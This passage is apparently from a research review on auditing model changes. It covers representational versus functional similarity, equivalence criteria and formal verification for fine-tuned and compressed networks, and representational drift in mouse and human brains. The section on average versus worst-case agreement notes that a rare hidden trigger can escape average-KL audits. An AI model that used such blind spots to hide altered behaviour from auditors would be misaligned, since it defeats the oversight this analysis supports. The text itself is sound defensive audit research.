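The follow-up also tests distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher classified pictures of birds into 33 classes, and a linear classifier could read attributes such as crest colour from its last layer with 92% accuracy. Students trained to minimise KL divergence from the teacher reached 93% accuracy on the classes, slightly better than the teacher, but a linear classifier could read the attributes from them with only 6% accuracy, where guessing gives 3%. Students trained to match the teacher's raw scores reached 92% on the classes, and the attributes could be read with 72% to 75% accuracy. An auditor comparing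 the first kind of student with its teacher would find a real internal difference, the loss of attributes such as crest colour, that did not reduce accuracy on the classes. The first kind may have lost the attributes simply because they imitated the teacher less well, since the students that matched raw scores were also closer to it in KL divergence. The researchers have not yet run the experiment on language models.

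### Hidden layers in linear networks

These theorems cover only the last activation, while most diffing tools examine layers in the middle of a model, where later layers can compensate for a change. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out exactly how much freedom this gives in the simplest network with a hidden layer:

output = W₂W₁x

Here the hidden activation is W₁x. As with the value and output weights of an attention head, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activation but not the output.

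The complete set of optimal weights is larger. Braun and colleagues divide the directions of the input space into those that matter for the task, those that occur in the training data but do not matter for the task, and those that never occur in the training data. W₁ can carry irrelevant directions into the hidden layer as long as W₂ cancels them. Two networks can therefore give the same outputs on all the training data even if one's hidden layer contains information that the other's lacks, a difference that no matrix Q can produce.

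The researchers call a solution task-agnostic if the table of similarities between inputs in the hidden layer (the table that CKA compares) depends on which optimal weights are chosen. In a task-specific solution, the training data determine this table, so the hidden activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Two groups of solutions are task-specific. One minimises the total size of the hidden activations and the weights in W₂, and the other minimises the total size of the weights in W₁ and W₂.

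Task-agnostic solutions allow almost any arrangement of hidden activations. For a task about items in a hierarchy, the researchers chose optimal weights that placed the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They also took a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants when plotted. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, although the probabilities could still change. The researchers also used transformations that preserve the outputs exactly, and these too were enough to give the digit classifier a task-agnostic similarity table.

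Comparing hidden activations can also miss a real change in function. If training changes W₂ but not W₁, the network computes a new function with the same hidden activations. When Braun and colleagues used one linear network's activations to predict another's, success depended mainly on whether the solutions were task-agnostic or task-specific, and little on whether the two networks computed the same function.

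### What noise rules out

Trained networks often do have representations that reflect their task, so something must favour such representations. Braun and colleagues tested three possible reasons: robustness to noisy inputs, robustness to noisy weights, and good performance on new data. Only robustness to noisy weights requires task-specific representations.

The reason is visible in a network with a single hidden unit that multiplies its input by 4. It can use the weights 2 and 2, or 8 and 0.5. If noise raises the input from 1 to 1.1, both versions output 4.4. If noise instead adds 0.1 to each weight, the first version outputs 2.1 × 2.1 = 4.41 and the second 8.1 × 0.6 = 4.86. The general formulas have the same form. For a network that fits the training data optimally, with X holding the training inputs, the expected errors are:

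with input noise: a constant + a multiple of ‖W₂W₁‖²

with weight noise: a constant + a multiple of (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²)

The effect of input noise depends only on the product W₂W₁, so it doesn't constrain how that product is split between the two matrices. Weight noise penalises large hidden activations and large readout weights separately, and only task-specific solutions minimise that penalty. The formula for weight noise assumes particular noise levels for the two matrices. The error on new data also depends only on the product, so a network can generalise as well as possible with task-agnostic activations.

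Braun and colleagues checked these results on digit classifiers. They changed each trained network in several ways that left its outputs on the data the same, then added noise and compared the error on test images with the original network's.

| Change to the network | With noisy inputs | With noisy weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale hidden units | Same as original | Error rises faster |
| Add hidden units with no outgoing weights | Same as original | Error rises faster |
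| Duplicate units and halve their outgoing weights | Same as original | Error rises faster, but the copies average out some noise |
| Change weights along input directions absent from the data | Error rises faster | Same as original |

The last row describes a dormant change. Suppose a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every image. The network multiplies that value by a weight, so the result is 0 whatever the weight is. Setting the weight to 1,000 would not change the output for any image in the collection, but a little noise in the corner would then disrupt the classifier's output. The other changes don't affect the output for any input, but only as long as nobody perturbs or rounds the weights.

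These results don't show which solution training will find. The digit classifiers started from small random weights and became task-specific without added noise. Braun and colleagues suggest that methods that keep weights small may have the same effect as selecting for robustness to weight noise. If so, the representations of actual models with nearly the same outputs vary much less than the elephant examples suggest.

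### Hidden layers in nonlinear networks

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove a result for nonlinear networks whose outputs training would determine uniquely, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the part of the network after a hidden layer changes distances between activations by a factor of at most 1 + L, then two such networks' activations at that layer agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²).

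The match is exact when L = 0, but a distortion of only 1% already makes the square root 0.14. The condition also excludes hidden units with no outgoing weights, because two activations can differ greatly in such a unit and still give the same output. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test. They also compared two independently trained copies of Pythia 160M, a small language model. After the best linear map, the average remaining error was 13% of the diameter of the set of activations. They call the alignment excellent, but the diameter is the distance between the two most distant activations, so an error of 13% still allows substantial differences.

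For small changes, one can calculate which hidden directions matter. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses an approximation for a small change δ to a hidden activation:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

The matrix G comes from the derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. In 99 tests on 11 language models, the measured KL divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted value, with a median of 1.000. If G is close to zero in some direction, the activation can move in that direction with hardly any effect on the next-token probabilities. But G has to be computed separately for each input, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may change the output on another.

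### Similarity relative to a task and an observer

Output similarity and representational similarity can be seen as points on one scale. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task Y if neither contains information about Y that the other lacks:

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

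The first term is the information that Z₂ adds about Y once Z₁ is known. If the condition holds for a detailed task, it holds for any coarser task whose answers follow from the detailed ones. For example, representations that agree on the information needed to name the breed of any cat or dog must also agree on the information needed to tell dogs from cats. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the input X, and representational similarity is functional similarity for that task. Representational similarity therefore implies functional similarity for any task whose answers can be computed from X, but functional similarity for a coarser task does not imply representational similarity.

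How similar two representations look also depends on the tools used to compare them. Almudévar and Ortega count only "usable" information, which a chosen family of predictors, such as linear maps, can extract. Activations rearranged into the shape of an elephant may look new to someone restricted to linear maps but familiar to someone who can train a flexible network to undo the rearrangement. A false positive found with linear maps can therefore disappear when the comparison allows a flexible network.

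One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, using learned connecting layers to feed one network's activations into the rest of another. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the probability that the combined network kept at least 95% of the original accuracy approached 1. Many combined networks also kept their accuracy when similarity was low. The study included no transformers or language models, and accuracy is a much coarser measure than next-token probabilities.

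Almudévar and Ortega claim that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. This seems to conflict with Braun and colleagues, who found networks with the same hidden activations and different functions, but the two papers define function differently. Almudévar and Ortega mean what a suitable readout could extract from a representation, while Braun and colleagues mean what the network's actual readout computes. An auditor needs the second definition, because fine-tuning may leave every activation at layer 10 unchanged and still alter the answers by changing layer 20.

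### Independently trained models

Models trained separately can differ internally while performing equally well. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in a simple grammatical task. They copied the heads' activations from one prompt into another and counted how often the answer changed to match the first prompt. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture but different random seeds needed two each. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate.

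Part of this difference comes from the choice of threshold, since a set of heads counts only if it succeeds often enough. At a 95% threshold, the number for one model went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy stayed about the same. A diffing tool that counts heads would report a change in mechanism each time, even if the success rates had only moved slightly across the threshold.

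Picozzi compared ten language models with different designs and origins by ranking pairs of texts from most to least similar. Rankings based on the models' next-token probabilities had an average correlation of 0.88 between models. Rankings based on distances between activations had a correlation of 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last. Despite this gap, the models could still represent the same things, because an invertible linear map can change all the distances and keep all the information.

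### Models with a shared starting point

Fine-tuned models start from their base model's representations, so a complete reshuffling like the one Nielsen and colleagues constructed is unlikely. But a shared starting point does not guarantee that representations stay similar. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that the CKA similarity between a fine-tuned image-and-text model and its starting point fell to 0.40. The outputs were also free to change, so this is not an example of models that behave the same but have different representations.

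Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. They measured changes in behaviours such as refusal and flattery, and in the internal directions linked to them. Larger changes in behaviour went with larger internal changes, with correlations of up to 0.95. Adding a penalty for KL divergence from the original model reduced both. In two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average change in behaviour from 4.68 to 2.29 percentage points. So a small KL divergence may be better evidence of similar representations between a model and its fine-tuned version than the theory guarantees for arbitrary pairs. But during ordinary fine-tuning, some behaviours partly returned to their original level while the activations kept moving further from those of the original model.

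Outputs can change before representations do, which is clearest in a small artificial language. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on text from a grammar with several interchangeable rules for expanding each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules, which had produced about half of their output. But replacing a permitted expression in the prompt with a synonym from an omitted rule still barely changed the last-layer activation, so the models still represented the two as equivalent.

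The representations changed only after orders of magnitude more training, long after the generated text had settled. Luo and colleagues attribute the late change to noise that accumulates in the weight updates. Halving the learning rate doubles the time until the models stop producing the deleted rules, but quadruples the time until the representations change. This late drift was dormant, because the models also became worse at predicting what follows a passage that contains deleted rules, and such passages no longer occurred in the fine-tuning data. An auditor who looked only at generated text would see no effect and might call the drift inert.

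## On which inputs must two models agree before a change counts as inert?

An auditor who calls a change inert has to specify the inputs, the measure of output and how much the two models may differ on that measure. For example, the late drift in the artificial-language experiment would count as inert on generated text but not on passages with deleted rules.

### Average and worst case

Let p(·|x) be the base model's next-token probabilities after an input x, and q(·|x) the fine-tuned model's. Let D be a distribution over inputs, which specifies how often each input occurs, and let e be a tolerance. The two models are equivalent on D to within e if:

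E_{x∼D} [ KL( p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x) ) ] ≤ e

Here E is the average over inputs drawn from D. To judge one change rather than all of fine-tuning, the auditor compares the fine-tuned model with a copy that lacks that change. The change is inert on D, to within e, if these two models meet the criterion. Setting e = 0 gives the earlier definition of an inert change.

Researchers who verify small networks mathematically usually demand agreement on every input. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call two networks ε-equivalent on a set X if:

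‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

The two standards give different results when the models rarely disagree. Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version give identical probabilities except on one input in 100,000, where the KL divergence is 5 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the base model is certain of the next token there, the fine-tuned model gives that token a probability of only 0.7%. The average over all inputs is 5/100,000, or 0.00005 nats. Fine-tuning that changed a 50% probability to 50.5% on every input would produce the same average. The average alone therefore cannot distinguish a barely noticeable shift from a hidden trigger.

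*SimCert* (2026), a method for comparing a network with its compressed version, uses an intermediate standard. The two networks' outputs must be within ε of each other on at least a share γ of inputs. In the paper's example, two compressed networks both fail the worst-case test, but one deviates on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. This standard can accept the first and reject the second, but even a γ of 99.999% would admit the trigger described above.

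Random testing can also miss rare disagreements. If two models disagree on a fraction r of inputs, the chance that n random prompts all miss the disagreement is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 10,000 and r = 0.0003, that chance is 5%, so if 10,000 prompts produce no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%. At a million queries a day, a rate of 0.03% would still mean 300 disagreements a day. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 at the same confidence would take about 300,000 prompts. These figures hold only if the prompts come from the same distribution as the queries.

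### Choosing the inputs

The table compares four possible input sets for the bank that fine-tuned a model to answer its customers.

| Input set | What "inert" means | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's fine-tuning data | The change plays no part in the trained task | Damage to the model's other abilities |
| General text from the web | Ordinary text prediction stays the same | Effects that appear only in customer conversations |
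| Expected customer queries | Customers will seldom or never meet the change | Rare queries and uses that nobody foresaw |
| Inputs chosen to provoke disagreement | A search found no input that reveals the change | Inputs that the search did not reach |

Fine-tuning data are a poor test of agreement between the base and fine-tuned models, since training was meant to make them differ there. They are more useful for testing whether a particular change contributed to the task. General text is easy to obtain, but expected queries are closest to what the bank wants to know about. The bank has to estimate those queries from past conversations, however, and customers may start asking about something else.

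The average disagreement over adversarially chosen inputs means little, because the auditor picks inputs on which the models disagree. The natural figure to report is the largest disagreement found, though the true maximum may be larger.

A finding that a change is inert applies only to D, the set of inputs the auditor chose. A weight applied to an input direction absent from D, like the black corner pixel in the digit classifier, can take any value without affecting the average over D. *BlockCert* (2025) treats certificates that record how closely a partly rebuilt model matches the original on given prompts as evidence about those prompts, with no guarantee for future inputs. In its test on the small model TinyLlama, the residual streams of the original and rebuilt models differed by about 0.38 on average and 2.03 in the worst layer, while the difference in perplexity was negligible.

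### Probabilities, text or task scores

The criterion above uses next-token probabilities, which reveal smaller differences than text or task scores do. The auditor has to decide whether e applies to each token or to a whole reply, because divergences add up across tokens. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 1 nat over a 1,000-token reply.

Small differences in scores can also change which token scores highest. If one model scores two tokens 5.1 and 5.0 and the other scores them 5.0 and 5.1, a program that always picks the highest-scoring token will choose a different one for each model. Teuber and colleagues found pairs of classifiers that were ε-equivalent on a region but did not always choose the same label.

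Users of a commercial model often see only the text it produces. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for whether an online service runs the model it advertises. The test compares replies from the service with replies from the published weights and checks whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. With about ten replies per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 services tested gave replies with a different distribution from those of Meta's released Llama weights.

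*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the same test much weaker on smaller quantised models. The test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, its false-positive rate for identical models. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model, which it attributes to differences in the software running them. A positive result therefore does not necessarily mean that the weights differ.

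Task scores can hide changes because gains and losses cancel. If fine-tuning corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others, accuracy stays the same. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 combinations of model and task. Changes to individual answers were about five times as large as the net difference in accuracy, and pairs with identical scores still disagreed on some questions. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

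*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used such a margin, set at 2 percentage points, to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, on classifying the safety of prompts. Full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.17 to 2.95. Because the interval includes values above and below 2, the test could not show whether the difference was within the margin.

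### Equal accuracy and unequal forgetting

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) studied models that did about equally well on the task they had learned but differed elsewhere. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks, both fully and with several versions of LoRA. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy and the LoRA versions reached between 86.8% and 87.4%.

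LoRA and full fine-tuning had changed the weights in different ways. A matrix stretches some directions more than others. Its singular vectors are these directions, ranked by their singular values, which measure the amount of stretching. The researchers call a singular vector of a fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every singular vector of the base matrix is below a chosen threshold. LoRA models often had intruder dimensions among the ten highest-ranked singular vectors of each matrix, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did.

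In LoRA models trained on MNLI at several learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions correlated at 0.97 with forgetting, which the researchers measured as error on a sample of RoBERTa's original training text. The number had no significant correlation with test accuracy, so an auditor who tested only on the task might call the intruder dimensions a false positive.

To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix:

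W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) σuvᵀ

Fine-tuning with LoRA can give a weight matrix an "intruder", a singular vector that was not inherited from the base model. In a model trained to recognise duplicate questions, scaling an intruder's singular value to 0.7 times its original size left test accuracy essentially unchanged and reduced forgetting on general text by 33.2%. Weakening a neighbouring singular vector inherited from the base model made forgetting worse. The removed part of the intruder therefore counts as nearly inert if the models are compared by their accuracy on the task, but not if they are compared on general text.

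Stronger edits sometimes also reduced performance on the task. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics with LoRA of rank 16 (the width of its thin matrices), setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by 46.5% but also lowered accuracy by 15%.

Later work supports the basic finding and explains more of it. *VeFA* (2025) also found intruders in LoRA models across several language tasks. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a formula that uses each layer's base weights to predict how strong the LoRA update's strongest direction must be for an intruder to appear. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers. Assigning every layer its model's median measured threshold would have achieved 83%, but the formula needs no such measurements. It also predicted which layers had higher thresholds, with a correlation of 0.66.

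Full fine-tuning avoids intruders because it spreads its update over hundreds of directions. In the two models that Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned, the strongest direction typically reached less than 1% of the critical strength. LoRA does not always produce intruders. At rank 256, they appeared in 91% of the layers of a Mistral model and in none of an OLMo-2 model. Retraining the Mistral model at half the learning rate reduced the share to 27%. Its perplexity on general text then rose by 1.12 instead of 4.71, and its score on mathematics problems did not fall.

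Counting intruders does not replace testing on general text. In *Beyond LoRA* (2026), a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa model had some of the fewest intruders but the worst generalisation among the methods compared. A comparison of forgetting also needs a measure of how much each model learned. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026), LoRA preserved nearly all of an image-and-text model's earlier abilities at the lowest learning rate but reached only 19% accuracy on the new tasks.

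### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can cover every input in a region, including untested ones. VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, uses a simple geometric shape to enclose all the activations that the region could produce, and carries this shape through each network layer by layer. It also carries a separate shape for the difference between the networks.

Tracking the difference can make the bounds much tighter. If x lies between −1 and 1, the function 2x ranges from −2 to 2, and 2.1x ranges from −2.1 to 2.1. From these ranges alone, the outputs might differ by as much as 4.1, but the difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size. For nonlinear steps, the tool must use shapes larger than necessary, so it may fail to prove equivalence even when the networks are equivalent. When it fails, it halves the region and tries each half.

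*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proved that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for deciding whether two networks always choose the same label. A single input can refute equivalence, but every known method that always reaches an answer can take time exponential in the network's size.

The largest networks in the benchmarks classify handwritten digits and have three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 2.9 million parameters. Llama 2 7B is more than 2,000 times larger. For the digit classifiers, the input regions contained only small alterations to particular images. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) still tested their method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. Their bounds on quantisation error were 70%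 to 85% narrower than an earlier method's for the smallest input regions, but the earlier method did better on larger ones.

Strict equivalence over a large region of inputs is hard to prove, and it is usually false because removing parts of a network almost always changes some answer. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring the same label only where the original network's confidence is at least δ. This allows proofs over larger regions, but it misses changes that appear only where the original's confidence is below δ.

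For language models, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves equivalence at the size of GPT-2, but the proof applies to an altered model, not to the original GPT-2. The researchers replaced a quote-handling mechanism with a symbolic program and verified the result on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) covers larger models but compares two programs that run the same weights. Its tool looks for rules that turn one program's calculation into the other's, proving some and testing others on random inputs. The tool found eight previously unknown problems that developers later confirmed, but it cannot show whether fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour. For full-size language models with different weights, the proofs that cover every input are algebraic and apply to transformations such as rotation and reordering.

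### Changes that matter only after further training or editing

A criterion based on current outputs leaves out changes that matter only when someone trains the model further or edits its weights. Such changes can exist even between models that agree on every possible input. Take the two networks from the discussion of noise, which both multiply their input by 4, one with weights 2 and 2 and the other with weights 8 and 0.5. Train each for one step to output 5 when the input is 1, with error ½(5 − w₁w₂)² and a learning rate of 0.01. Each weight then grows by 0.01 times the other weight:

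first network: 2.02 × 2.02 = 4.08

second network: 8.005 × 0.58 = 4.64

The same training step moved the second network's output eight times as far.

Weight edits can expose such differences in language models too, as rounding to 4 bits did for the Qwen models trained with and without a learned rotation. Xie and Alanwar multiplied LoRA updates by various factors and measured perplexity on general text. At the original strength, perplexity was 7.2 for a Llama model trained on mathematics and 6.7 for a Qwen model trained to follow instructions. At four times that strength, it was 15,562 for the Llama model and 7.8 for the Qwen model. The comparison is not controlled, since the models and tasks differed, but perplexity before the edit gave little indication of how much it would rise.

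The evidence on further training is less clear. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Both methods did equally well on the first task, but the LoRA models then lost earlier abilities much faster. However, LoRA and fully fine-tuned models already differed on general text after training on a single task, so a test on that text could have told them apart without further training. Each model was also trained with the same method throughout, and every new task added more intruder dimensions to the LoRA models. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the later loss came from a weakness left by the first task.

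A wider criterion would include what people may do to the model after the audit. Let T be a list of modifications, such as rounding to 4 bits or fine-tuning on a particular dataset, with "no modification" as one entry. Let M and M′ be the models without and with the change, and let t(M) stand for the next-token probabilities of M after modification t. The change is inert relative to D, e and T if:

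E_{x∼D} [ KL( t(M) ‖ t(M′) ) ] ≤ e for every t in T

T cannot include every possible edit. Setting hidden unit 7 to zero removes different units from a model and a copy with its hidden units reordered, so a harmless reordering would fail the test. Training also involves chance. Before blaming a gap on the change, the auditor needs to know how far apart two training runs from the same model would end up.

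A company that keeps a model's weights private and will never alter them only needs to compare the two models unmodified. A developer who publishes the weights cannot know what others will do with them, and should at least also compare the models after quantisation and common kinds of fine-tuning.

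## What do drifting brain representations show about change without a change in behaviour?

When neuroscientists follow the same neurons in an animal for weeks, they often find that the neurons' responses change even though the animal performs a learned task as well as before. They call this representational drift. For example, a neuron that used to fire when a mouse passed the middle of a maze may later fire near the end, or stop firing anywhere in the maze. Much of the research concerns how behaviour stays the same despite this drift, and some of the answers also apply to comparisons between models.

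### A month in the parietal cortex

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. The colour of the walls at the start, white or black, indicated whether to turn left or right for a reward. Once the mice had mastered the task, the researchers spent about a month imaging neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which links what an animal senses to what it does. In other mice, they suppressed activity there on some trials, and correct turns fell from about 85% to just above chance. The task therefore seems to depend on this area, although the suppression may have spread beyond it.

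On a typical day, about 29% of active neurons had activity that differed between left-turn and right-turn trials, but only about 2% of neurons showed such a difference on every day the researchers could identify them. After about 20 days, a neuron whose activity had followed the mouse's position, running or other measured behaviour was more likely to have lost or changed that relationship than kept it.

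The researchers also trained decoders, simple programs that predict the trial type from the activity of many neurons. A decoder trained on one day did worse on later days but stayed above chance for more than a week. Driscoll and colleagues explain that most of the changing neurons gained or lost a preference for one trial type, while fewer than 5% switched their preference from one type to the other.

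*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the recordings from four of the mice with decoders for position, speed and direction of view. Decoders trained and tested on the same day had an average position error of 47 cm in a maze 4.5 m long, compared with about 1.5 m for guessing. The researchers then fitted a single decoder to 7 to 10 sessions spread over 7 to 15 days. It performed slightly but significantly worse than a new decoder for each day, but clearly better than a fixed decoder did on simulated data with random drift, so the real drift cannot have been entirely random.

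### Changes that a readout misses

Suppose another brain area reads a group of N neurons by multiplying their activities x by weights w and adding up the results. If drift changes the activities by d, the readout becomes:

w·(x + d) = w·x + w·d

A change d in the activities leaves a readout with weights w the same when w·d = 0. With weights (2, 1), for example, activities of (5, 4) give 14. Adding d = (1, −2) turns the activities into (6, 2), which also give 14, while adding (1, 0) would give 16. The changes that satisfy w·d = 0 fill N − 1 of the N dimensions, and neuroscientists call them the null coding space. Each additional independent readout removes one dimension from this space.

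Drift can fall mostly into this space by chance. In N dimensions, the squared cosine between w and a random direction averages 1/N, so with 100 neurons only about a tenth of a random change's length typically lies along w. Driscoll and colleagues therefore argue that most of the drift can have no effect on the readout even if the brain does not steer it. But the part along w accumulates. If each day's change is random and independent, the typical error in the readout grows with the square root of the number of days, so it is ten times as large after 100 days as after one.

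Rule and colleagues measured how closely the drift lined up with the directions that encode the mouse's place in the maze. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect alignment, the average was 0.15, and random drift would seldom have exceeded 0.07. Alignment with the directions in which activity varies from trial to trial was higher, at 0.36. Some of the drift therefore lies outside the null coding space, and a fixed readout would eventually fail. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (Godin and Thivierge, 2026) notes that other experiments and models increasingly support the same conclusion.

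### Redundancy and moving readouts

A fixed readout can last for days partly because the code is redundant. In the parietal recordings, the best 50 to 100 neurons gave about as much information on position as the whole sample. Many sets of weights work about equally well on any one day, so a single compromise set may work tolerably on several days. However, the best neurons changed from day to day, and at most 1% of them ranked in the top tenth every day.

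Over longer periods, the readout would have to change along with the code. Rule and colleagues simulated a readout that corrects its weights slightly after each error. Its weights had to change by about 10% a day to follow the real drift, and by 93% a day to do equally well on simulated random drift. They consider 10% achievable for real synapses, and pooling 1,238 neurons from several mice reduced the requirement to less than 4%. But the simulated readout learned from the mouse's true position, and it is still a hypothesis that the brain has comparable error signals.

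Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, simulated a readout that never receives the right answer after the first day. It uses patterns of neurons being active together to infer how the code has changed. It works better when a few neurons change abruptly than when all of them change slightly, because slight changes are hard to distinguish from noise. The researchers found such abrupt changes in the recordings from the parietal cortex and in others from mouse visual cortex. Even so, a readout that receives only neural activity cannot always distinguish a change in the code from a change in the outside world.

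### Smell and sight

Evidence from the sense of smell is harder to reconcile with a fixed readout. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) followed 379 neurons in the piriform cortex of six mice for 32 days. Many researchers believe this region identifies odours. A classifier trained on the first day's responses, using the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff, was 74% accurate on that day and 33% accurate on day 32, where guessing gives 25%. Training a classifier on several earlier days did not help. The similarities between responses to different odours also changed, so a rotation of the code cannot account for all of the drift.

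Most of these recordings involved no task. In one experiment, however, mice learned that an odour predicted a foot shock, and they kept trying to escape the odour for the rest of the experiment. Its representation still drifted at about the same rate as those of neutral odours, roughly one degree a day. Daily exposure to an odour more than halved the drift rate, but only while the exposure continued. Schoonover and colleagues question whether the piriform cortex is where the brain ultimately identifies odours. If it is not, behaviour may be stable because it relies on another area.

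Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, found a milder form of drift in brain scans of eight people who looked at photographs over about a year. For each small region of the visual cortex, they fitted a model that predicts the response from the picture. The predictions got worse as more sessions separated fitting from testing. Subtracting each region's average response in each session removed this trend, so the drift was mainly a shift that was the same for every picture. Such a shift b changes a linear readout with weights w by w·b for every picture, so the difference between the readouts for any two pictures stays the same.

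Roth and Merriam also measured how dissimilar the responses to different pictures were, much as CKA does for models, and these dissimilarities stayed stable. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, note that rotations leave such measures unchanged, so their stability does not guarantee that a fixed readout would work. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* cites earlier studies in which drift within single areas was consistent with such rotations. A brain would have to adjust its readouts to match the rotation, as engineers do when they rotate a transformer, while the animal goes on behaving normally.

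### Unmeasured changes in behaviour

Some apparent drift may come from changes in behaviour or sensory input that nobody measured. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the eyes of 14 adults who looked at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. The way a person looked at the same photograph differed more between sessions that were further apart. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each photograph that the person had viewed least and fed the result to an image-recognition network. The network's activations drifted in every layer they examined, even though its weights were fixed. They recorded no brain activity, so the study does not show how much of the drift in real brains comes from eye movements.

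Changes in arousal and running can have a similar effect. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* reports drift in many brain areas while animals viewed natural images, including a part of the hippocampus that did not reliably represent the images. Driscoll and colleagues had checked for this problem in the parietal cortex and found that neural activity differed somewhat between trials on which the mice behaved differently, but changed far more over time.

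*Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) reports a tightly controlled test of this explanation in the hippocampus, where "place cells" fire when an animal is in a particular location. Mice ran on a treadmill through a virtual track. The researchers also delivered scented air through a nose cone and played white noise to mask other sounds (Simmons, 2025, *Memories Of Places "Drift" In The Brain*). Of 391 place cells in six mice, only 164 (42%) responded to the same place on day five as on day one. Differences in the sensory environment or in behaviour did not detectably alter the rate of drift. That makes hidden changes in behaviour an unlikely explanation for most hippocampal drift, but it does not rule them out in visual cortex, where eye movements directly change the input.

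Drift in one area can also depend on the areas that send it input. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) markedly reduced drift in one part of the hippocampus by inhibiting neurons upstream of it. Similarly, a difference between two models at layer 20 may have originated at layer 10.

### Drift in simulated networks

Researchers usually attribute drift to changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, simulated networks in which the connections stayed fixed and only the neurons' excitability (how easily they fire) varied from day to day. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less, so they take over part of its work and their preferred inputs appear to shift. A simulated network of 2,592 neurons showed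 drift similar to that seen in several experiments, while a fixed readout continued to reconstruct the input equally well.

In the simulation, a decoder that the researchers fitted to one day did poorly on other days, but one fitted to many days came close to the best possible performance. So when a fitted decoder fails, the brain's own readout may still be working, and the apparent loss of information may come from the analysis. The parietal results are partly consistent with this, since a decoder fitted to several days worked almost as well as decoders fitted to each day separately. The olfactory results fit less well, although Schoonover and colleagues could train their classifier for day 32 on at most four earlier test days.

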